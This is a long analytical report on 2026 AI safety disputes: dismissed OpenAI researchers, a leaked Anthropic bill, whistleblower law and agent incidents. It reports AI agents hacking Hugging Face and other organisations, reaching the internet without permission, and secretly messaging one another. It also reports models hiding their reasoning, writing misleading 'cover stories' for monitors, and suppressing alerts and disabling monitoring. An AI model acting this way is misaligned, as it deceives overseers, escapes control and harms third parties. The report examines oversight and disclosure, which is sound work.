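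Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of those chats were set to delete messages after a chosen time. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three researchers to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

Each of them describes a different explanation from OpenAI:

- Korbak says the company told him that he had breached its trust by using unsanctioned channels to contact a third party, and that it objected to how he had communicated with METR.
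- Balesni says the company told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations.
- Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she said that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, that the IT department hadn't acted on her request to remove it, and that she had opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive at once.

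An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with Wang's access itself. She said Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

On October 8 the three dismissed researchers posted an open letter to OpenAI's leadership. They denied being the source of The Information's story and said they had acted within the company's working norms, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They urged OpenAI to admit outside safety auditors, as it had promised, to keep its models open to monitoring, and to let its researchers continue talking to outside experts.

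OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also alleged "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", without saying what this was. The company denied that the researchers' safety concerns played any part in its decision. It said it agreed with them about monitoring and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. In a further statement to NPR, which KJZZ carried, it said the three had broken policies more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an evaluation group.

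Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. OpenAI has not identified the information that the researchers allegedly mishandled. In its public explanation, it doesn't accuse them of giving The Information the story that prompted the investigation. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the site. The disappearing messages prove little, because deleting a conversation removes evidence of innocence as well as guilt, and Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

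The researchers haven't proved retaliation either. Wiblin thinks the differing explanations made the stated reasons look like pretexts. The explanations might also have differed because there were three separate breaches, or because the company was reluctant to discuss individual employees. OpenAI had tolerated blunt public criticism from Balesni and Korbak for weeks, which fits its claim that their opinions weren't the problem. Both sides could be partly right if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against someone else.

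### The effect on colleagues

A dismissal can frighten other employees even when the employer had good grounds, because they see the punishment but not the evidence. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. These are second-hand reports from people in a dispute with the company, so they don't show how widespread the fear is. But an auditor who depends on staff to point out problems could miss a lot even if only a few stay silent.

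There is little sign that the leak about Astra's design improved safety. OpenAI agreed in October that keeping models open to monitoring "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", but it said it had long held this position and didn't promise to change Astra. If employees now tell outsiders less, the leak will have made OpenAI harder to observe.

Representative Greg Casar and nineteen other House Democrats responded to the dismissals on October 29 by asking Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to continue its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They sent 11 sets of questions, due by November 13, including what the three researchers had shared and with whom. As members of the minority party, they had no power to compel an answer.

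### The leak of Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating a draft. A company spokesperson said the proposal would let the government block dangerous uses of the most powerful models and require developers to submit to independent evaluation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

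The draft set strict conditions for suspending a model. The danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, and had to involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It also had to come from a specified source, such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would be the only agency that could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Wiblin adds that an order would expire after 45 days, and that the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it.

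The draft would also have replaced, or preempted, state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the draft was also written to stop states from suspending models on catastrophic-risk grounds. Wiblin points out that the relevant clause was not connected to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so the text as written would have let states keep that power. He thinks the drafters probably meant to remove that power.

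Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The bill would require evaluators to hold a licence and would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders restricting models, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, and developers could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

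Opinion of the draft was mixed. Bullock also called it "pretty reasonable" and said that Anthropic had done more than other labs by proposing a bill at all. Hashim praised its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. But Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the bill would leave people less protected against catastrophes than existing law does, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, attacked it for the opposite reason, saying it could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026).

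Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft on October 18 in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that members of Congress had wanted to see the company's June policy framework as a bill, that the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic would like to see in law, and that the damage thresholds came from California law. He argued that a court should apply a meaningful standard because a government could abuse the power to halt a model. Anthropic had some reason to fear this, since the Trump administration had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

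Cimino also admitted that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He said the company would also re-examine the damage thresholds and look for ways to stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator. He offered only further discussion on blocking models. According to Wiblin, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but blamed poor communication.

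The promise to revise the draft came two days after the leak and responded to criticism of the leaked text, so exposure very probably caused it. The promise has required little of Anthropic so far, since the draft has no legal force. Anthropic had published no revised version by October 22, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill as an early, private draft on November 5. The leak did let outsiders compare what the company was asking for in private with its public position. In June Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". The draft's critics and Cimino disagree about whether it was strong enough to meet that condition.

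### Axios's report on unreleased models

In November more employees spoke to the press, this time anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on November 24, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be solved, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

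The sources told Axios that some models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading "cover story" explanations to satisfy human monitors. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first. Because Axios had so many sources, it is unlikely to have mistaken one person's complaint for a wider mood. But the article named no models and gave no test results, so readers couldn't judge how often the behaviour occurred or how artificial the tests were.

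In reply to Mills, OpenAI pointed to new safety rules that might delay its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold models back "even when it costs us", and had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. Both companies had taken these steps before the article appeared, so they are not evidence that the article changed anything.

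Politicians quickly responded. Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price in early trading that day, but no evidence links the fall to the article.

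Developers could respond to such a story by becoming less visible. According to Axios, staff have debated whether to stop releasing frontier models and reserve them for internal use. Outsiders could then no longer test the most capable models or complain about them, even though the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

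The number of sources is also relevant to the dispute at OpenAI. Employees of the two companies evidently kept talking to journalists after October 1, so the dismissals did not silence everyone. In September, however, researchers had criticised their employers under their own names, and readers can't question an anonymous source or check what that person could have known.

### Outside pressure and the need for confidentiality

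Wiblin wants more people to hold AI companies to account, including staff who object loudly or resign, journalists who uncover hidden facts, and experts who can explain them. He argues that such efforts have achieved a remarkable amount given how small they are. He thinks AI is developing so fast that governments will often act too late, while public outrage can put pressure on a company immediately. He also thinks this pressure works because many people inside these companies want to do the right thing, and outside criticism helps them win arguments.

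The draft bill supports part of Wiblin's case. Anthropic had shown it only to a small number of congressional offices, so its own staff and outside experts had little chance to object until somebody leaked it. After two days of criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it, but Wiblin thinks the revision would still deny states any power to halt a model. In these cases, companies also changed their statements more readily than their conduct.

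Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. A new model design can be very valuable to a competitor, and Anthropic excluded "model architectures" from what its staff should share with METR because it saw a high risk of leaks. Foreign governments may also want the information. The Free Press Journal reported that police arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI weeks before the dismissals became public. A company that suspects a leak can't immediately tell whether the source is a worried researcher or a spy.

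A leak can also harm the leaker's own cause. When The Information reported on Astra's design, Pachocki worried that the story would start an industry-wide race to build models that people can't monitor. Rivals who read that a less transparent design is more powerful may decide to try it.

Confidentiality can help safety by letting employees be frank with one another. OpenAI said after the dismissals that its researchers argue about safety every day, often very critically, and that this work requires "a high degree of trust". Employees who expect their messages to appear in a newspaper may stop writing down doubts or inviting critics to meetings. The company then loses a chance to correct mistakes before anyone is hurt. But employees also won't speak frankly if they think their employer might later use what they say as grounds to dismiss them.

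The two positions are often compatible, because an employee can often report a danger without revealing how to build the model. Balesni says he tried to do this by removing company secrets from his proposal before sharing it. This is harder when the design itself is the danger, as critics feared with Astra, because a public description helps rivals and a vague warning gives outsiders nothing to check. A confidential report to a regulator avoids both problems if the law protects the employee and the regulator understands the report.

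### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a covered employee who reports concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Developers cannot use contracts or company policies to take away this right to report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act's transparency rules.

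The law also helps employees prove their case. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who reported the concern.

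The protection has three large gaps:

- **Who is covered.** It applies only to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors and most other engineers fall outside it, although older California law protects employees in general who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities.
- **Whom they may tell.** It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, the public or a private group such as METR.
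- **What they may report.** A catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who warns of poor monitoring might not qualify without good reason to expect harm on that scale.

SB 53 therefore didn't specifically protect most of the public speech in these cases, including the July letter, Coxon's warning and what people told Axios. Safety researchers such as Korbak and Balesni might count as covered employees, and Balesni's conversations with executives might count as protected reports if they described a sufficiently serious danger. Their conversations with Greenblatt and METR probably would not count as protected reports. A company can thus treat contact with outside safety experts as misconduct without necessarily breaking this law, even if it has publicly promised to work with them.

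Federal law had not filled these gaps by mid-October 2026. Congress had passed no federal AI law, The Straits Times reported, and was out of session until after the November elections. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report AI dangers to federal authorities, even if those dangers break no existing law. Anthropic's draft would also require developers to protect whistleblowers, and Cimino said the draft would leave states free to pass their own whistleblower laws.

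## The agent incidents of 2026 and the decisions that followed

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by running code or using websites. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests of the agents' hacking skills. Many of the dates are now public, so readers can compare when each developer found out, when outsiders found out, and when the developer acted. A developer that acts before outsiders know about an incident can't be responding to an outcry over it, although it may expect one.

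The table also includes agents' activity on government websites and an incident during training. The dates for Meta and Google come from a list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises a lawsuit against OpenAI that includes the Australian case.

| Incident and when it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew, and how | What the developer decided | When it decided |
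|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July 11–13 | July 20, after partial warnings in May and June | July 16, from Hugging Face, which didn't know whose agents they were; July 21, from OpenAI | To stop the tests, then to delay some training | July 19 for the tests; the training delay was public by August 18 |
| Anthropic's Claude models breach three organisations, from April | July 23–24 | July 30, from Anthropic | To stop all hacking tests, then to pause some training | July 23 for the tests; before August 31 for the training |
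| Meta's Muse model hacks a company, before August 5 | By August 5 | August 5, from Meta | KTVU mentions no decision | – |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies, May | By September 18 | September 18, from Google, after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal | KTVU mentions no decision | – |
| OpenAI models access Australian government websites, including the Medicare portal, June | By September 10 | By November 16 at the latest, through California's lawsuit | To tell the Australian government | September 10 |
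| OpenAI agents exceed their instructions on US government websites, summer | By September 25 | September 25, from OpenAI | To warn the agencies | By September 25 |
| An OpenAI model gets internet access during training, September 20 | About September 20 | Late September, from OpenAI | To pause work on its most capable models | About September 20, until October 1 |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another in May, and some reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed this late that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on June 27, but on-call staff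 decided they didn't need to stop the test.

In early July the agents crashed an internal service by overloading it. OpenAI's security team repaired it and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage didn't know the agents were communicating or understand why that mattered. Within days the agents were in contact again. They then broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

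Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. On July 16 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own systems, and it began stopping the tests that day. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and told Hugging Face and the public on July 21.

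OpenAI therefore began stopping the tests before anyone had publicly blamed it. Its decision to disclose is easier to attribute to the risk of exposure. The victim had records of the attack and the police had a complaint, so somebody was likely to trace the agents to OpenAI eventually. If that had happened after weeks of silence, OpenAI would have faced anger over a cover-up as well as the attack.

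It is harder to say why OpenAI responded so much more strongly in July than in May or June. By late July the agents had seriously harmed another company, and the public knew about it. Either the harm or the publicity could explain the change, but they came too close together to separate their effects. Poor internal communication also explains part of the earlier inaction. The people who could have stopped the tests didn't have all the relevant information, and more publicity would not necessarily have fixed that.

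After the attack, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, restricted agents' access to the internet and used more computing power to monitor them. On August 26 it published a technical report, which included the warnings the company had missed. METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation the same day. Outsiders then knew far more about how OpenAI tests its models than they had in June.

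### Anthropic's search for similar incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check whether Claude had done the same thing. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its hacking tests that day after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three breaches. It began contacting the affected organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30.

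The review eventually covered 141,006 test runs. The earliest breach dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed their breaches either. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment.

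Nobody outside Anthropic and Irregular appears to have known about these breaches on July 23, so public criticism of them can't have caused the halt. But publicity about OpenAI contributed, because Anthropic says it began looking in response to OpenAI's disclosure. This is good evidence that one developer's disclosure can improve another's safety decisions. The disclosure showed Anthropic where to look, which can help even when nobody threatens to punish the company.

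The threat of exposure may also have mattered. After July 21, any journalist could have asked Anthropic whether its models had ever escaped a test, and any of the three victims could have found traces of the intrusion. The only available account of Anthropic's motives is its own. Even so, the two-day gap makes it unlikely that Anthropic would have started such a large review that week without OpenAI's announcement.

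Anthropic had resumed both internal and external hacking tests by August 31, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It now expected outside testers to check that a test environment was sealed before using it, and to have a monitor that could end a test if a model went out of bounds. For several weeks, Anthropic had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Most of that training had resumed, but some still awaited further checks.

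Anthropic had made other safety decisions that slowed its work before any of the incidents became public. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model was learning to earn rewards by cheating. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features.

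These decisions suggest that a developer will sometimes accept delays even without a public scandal, perhaps because a cheating model is also a worse product. But Anthropic chose to describe the decisions in August, when it had a reputation to repair, and outsiders have no list of the times it saw a problem and carried on. Anthropic also admits that its security drive had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside contractors, where the breaches happened.

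### Incidents that took longer to emerge

Meta disclosed on August 5 that a "misconfiguration" during testing by the contractor Irregular had let its Muse model reach the internet, where the model hacked another company. Irregular had also run the tests in which Claude broke into three organisations, and it had started its own investigation by the time Anthropic published. Anthropic's review seems likely to have helped bring Meta's incident to light, although nobody has confirmed this. When several developers use the same contractor, they can learn of a shared weakness from one developer's disclosure.

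The day before, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had reported an incident from its own hacking tests. The institute had deliberately given Anthropic's Mythos 5 model internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. In that case the public learned about the model's behaviour from an evaluator.

Google took much longer to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. It did so only on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported similar failures, and Anthropic had publicly encouraged other developers to search their records. Either Google knew about its own incident during the summer and its rivals' disclosures didn't persuade it to follow, or it didn't know because it hadn't searched its records or hadn't searched them well enough. The date Google found out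 would show which explanation is right.

The Australian case also involved a long delay. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, but OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government until September 10. OpenAI had publicly admitted the Hugging Face attack seven weeks earlier, so a general refusal to discuss such incidents doesn't explain the delay.

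The delay in warning victims may have come from the size of the search. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reported on October 1 that OpenAI was going through roughly 50 petabytes of data on what its models had done, and expected this to take months. The company had notified more than 100 organisations by September 26, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI couldn't warn victims about intrusions it hadn't found yet, but it controlled how many people worked on the search and how quickly they sent out warnings, so a slow search doesn't fully excuse late warnings.

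On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. Condon (2026) describes two of the cases in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. In one, agents found access keys on a Department of Education website but gathered only public information. In the other, agents copied public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. Both agencies said they had found no sign of serious harm.

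Outsiders also suspected OpenAI's agents of more incidents than OpenAI confirmed. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI models, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's website. Three days later it reported attempts to hack a Canadian government website. These resembled the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to them.

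### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI paused training twice that summer and autumn. The first pause became widely known on August 18, when Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI said the pause had lasted two weeks for training meant to prepare its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold longer, until August 28, two days after it published its report on the attack.

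OpenAI said it tightened its safeguards in August both because of the attack and because of the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. Publicity could have influenced the timing or length of the pause, but the company had a good technical reason to stop. Its investigators had found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, so continuing to train that way could have made the next model more likely to repeat the attack.

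OpenAI announced the second pause on September 25, hours after disclosing its agents' behaviour on US government websites. The timing made it look at first as if the news had forced the company to stop.

Later accounts point to a different cause. On September 20, a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) links the pause to this incident and reports that training resumed on October 1. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on a Chinese technology site, adds that the halt lasted 11 days. An 11-day halt ending on October 1 would have begun on September 20, so OpenAI probably stopped training about five days before it told the public. However, the 11 days may count from when OpenAI halted the affected training run, with the wider pause starting a little later.

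If OpenAI did stop that quickly, the government website story didn't cause the pause. But the company was already under intense scrutiny and had good reason to expect any new escape to become public. Publicity over the July attack may therefore have made it quicker to stop in September.

OpenAI announced this pause within days of starting it, but the public took much longer to learn that it had ended. Reuters reported the return to training as news on October 23, three weeks after it happened. Anyone relying on OpenAI's September statement could reasonably have believed for most of October that the company was still not training its most capable models.

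OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Before restarting, it barred its training systems from the internet and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used piece of software, and OpenAI fixed those in its own systems. These are substantial steps, but OpenAI itself set the standard for resuming and decided that it had met that standard.

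On November 18 OpenAI published a fuller account of its policy, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, internal use and public release. According to IT之家, OpenAI said it now asks for stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, and accepts that this will slow releases. It also described a "Control Room" that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. This faster way to stop models could be useful, since OpenAI had said in September that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

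Both pauses had therefore ended well before the November statement. Outside checks of the new safeguards were limited. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes.

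### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. The company said it had to weigh the model's greater capability against its unauthorised behaviour. The halt looks more costly than most of the product changes that followed public complaints in 2025, since OpenAI had already paid to develop a model it now could not sell.

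Users had never had access to GPT-6.1 Astra, so the decision wasn't a response to their complaints. The most direct explanation is the internal test results. But it was also a particularly bad week to release another model that exceeded its instructions, because reporters were already writing about escaped agents, and OpenAI could not have claimed to be surprised if customers had then suffered damage.

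The decision delayed the next generation of Astra but didn't end it. By early December OpenAI was offering Astra and Sol 6.2 models to other companies, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The later release doesn't establish that OpenAI had solved the problem, since the company may instead have added restrictions around the model or decided to accept more risk.

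OpenAI was under financial pressure when it released the newer models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below an internal forecast. The article's sources largely blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. These figures suggest that the company couldn't delay releases without worrying about sales, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the shelved model would have earned.

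### Publicity and other possible causes

Legal risk probably played little direct part in the earliest decisions. When OpenAI stopped its tests on July 19, it had not yet linked its agents to Hugging Face, so it had no reason to think the police complaint concerned it. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the last week of August, after the first training pause, and other states asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI's lawyers could have anticipated these demands, so legal risk could still have influenced the August pause and what OpenAI said about it.

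By September the legal threat was more concrete. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said that month that his office was examining OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026). OpenAI therefore had a legal reason, on top of any safety reason, to pause after the September 20 incident and to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because continuing would have given prosecutors useful evidence.

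Commercial motives can also favor caution. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, said experts suspected that both companies wanted to look responsible before selling shares to the public, and to shape any future rules. OpenAI's spokeswoman partly cited the recent pause in answering the agency's questions. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harms AI already causes, including its use in war.

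These suspicions explain the companies' speeches better than their pauses. A company loses little by warning about superintelligence, but when it pauses training it loses time while rivals keep working. If OpenAI had mainly wanted good publicity, it could have announced its September pause immediately instead of waiting several days, and it would have had less reason to shelve a finished model. The commercial explanation is more plausible for Anthropic's later delay of a training run. Anthropic announced that delay 11 days after its shares began trading, and Amodei said that no incident had caused it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

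The incidents themselves best explain the first emergency decisions, because developers stopped their tests or training as soon as they understood that a model had escaped. Publicity probably had more influence on what happened next. In May, OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission but did not start a company-wide review. After the July attack became public, the company searched months of records, warned more than 100 organisations and let outside investigators publish a report. Anthropic began its review because of another company's disclosure.

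The decisions that followed the 2026 agent incidents do better on the four questions for judging whether exposure caused a decision than those that followed the 2025 product scandals. The pauses were a real sacrifice for developers, and outsiders learned more afterwards. But the order of events often suggests that internal discovery was the immediate cause, and most of the pauses lasted only days or weeks. The new safeguards will have to last longer than that to make much difference.

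### Official inquiries and the California lawsuit

Governments in the United States began several investigations. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Press reports said that its inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, though the disclosure gave investigators more to ask about. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach itself in September.

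California went furthest, with Attorney General Bonta's office subpoenaing OpenAI in October and suing it on November 16. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he blamed the attack on a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, adds that he accused the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out" one company for a problem that every major developer had found. No court had ruled on the allegations.

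California's new AI safety law didn't cover the break-in, so Bonta based the state's case on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, meaning activities that endanger a community. Public knowledge of the attack may have helped him do so, since a business practices case can rely on the difference between what a company told the public and what it did.

In its lawsuit, the state seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If a court counted each time as one violation, the total would be about $200,000 per defendant, which OpenAI earned roughly every two minutes in November. A court could count violations differently and arrive at a much larger sum. The other requests probably matter more. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from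 unlawful conduct.

The figure of 80 came from OpenAI, which had reported the incidents to the attorney general's office. Not all of them were confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also cited OpenAI's admission in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's disclosures therefore gave the state some of the evidence for its lawsuit.

OpenAI searched its records widely, reported more than 80 incidents and was sued. A developer that never looked would have had nothing to report, so others may conclude that a detailed search of their own records is legally dangerous. Prosecutors can hardly ignore an admission, and publishing one shouldn't free a company from responsibility. But a court or regulator could make developers less reluctant to search by reducing penalties for prompt, voluntary disclosure and treating failure to investigate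 as a separate offence.

### President Trump's position on guardrails

The incidents did not immediately persuade President Donald Trump to support new rules. On September 14, two days after Amodei had called for slower development, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (Boak, 2026) reports that he called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy". He also claimed credit for stopping Anthropic from doing bad, or potentially bad, things, so he did not object to all government control over developers.

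Trump kept to this position in late September, after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done on US government websites. He said the country wouldn't be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and intended to stay there. His main domestic step that month was a voluntary accord with six technology companies, which created no new legal duties.

His tone changed in November. When CBS asked whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, he said the risks were manageable and added, "I don't mind guardrails." The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that he was also open to working with Democrats on safeguards. He still didn't want regulation to leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions.

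Between these statements, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections and were due to take control in January, according to Vesti.bg's *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки*. Trump would then need their votes to pass any AI law, which gave him a reason to sound more flexible whatever he thought about the risks. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% on November 5 amid investors' fears that the new Congress would regulate the industry more strictly.

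The election explains Trump's change of tone more convincingly than any single incident, because he had rejected guardrails after the Hugging Face attack and dismissed calls to slow down after the disclosures about government websites. The incidents could still have influenced him indirectly if they changed how people voted, but the election result alone doesn't show how many people voted with AI in mind. Trump could also easily change course again, since he didn't say which guardrails he would accept.

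## Who decides what evaluators and regulators may publish

Evaluators and regulators can learn far more about a developer's work than the public can, but they often can't publish it. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with almost as much access as an employee. They might read training records, interview researchers and test unreleased models, but the developer usually has a say in what the evaluator can tell anyone else.

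### Why information about risk is often secret

Facts that show whether a model is dangerous may also help rivals or attackers. A description of how someone got past a model's safeguards shows that the safeguards are weak, but also gives attackers instructions. Explaining why a company's research has sped up would help outsiders judge how soon more dangerous models might arrive, but would also help competitors catch up.

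Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the company shows evaluators safety information it can't publish, and they report on the risks. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. This arrangement can work if readers trust the evaluator. But a developer that can remove anything it considers confidential from an evaluator's report could also remove findings that are merely embarrassing, and readers might not be able to tell.

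Evaluators also depend on developers for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that they feared developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack.

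An evaluator that criticizes a developer doesn't always lose access to it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before. This is only one case, and METR is freer than most evaluators to criticize developers. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

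### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Evaluators set out minimum conditions in a public letter: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

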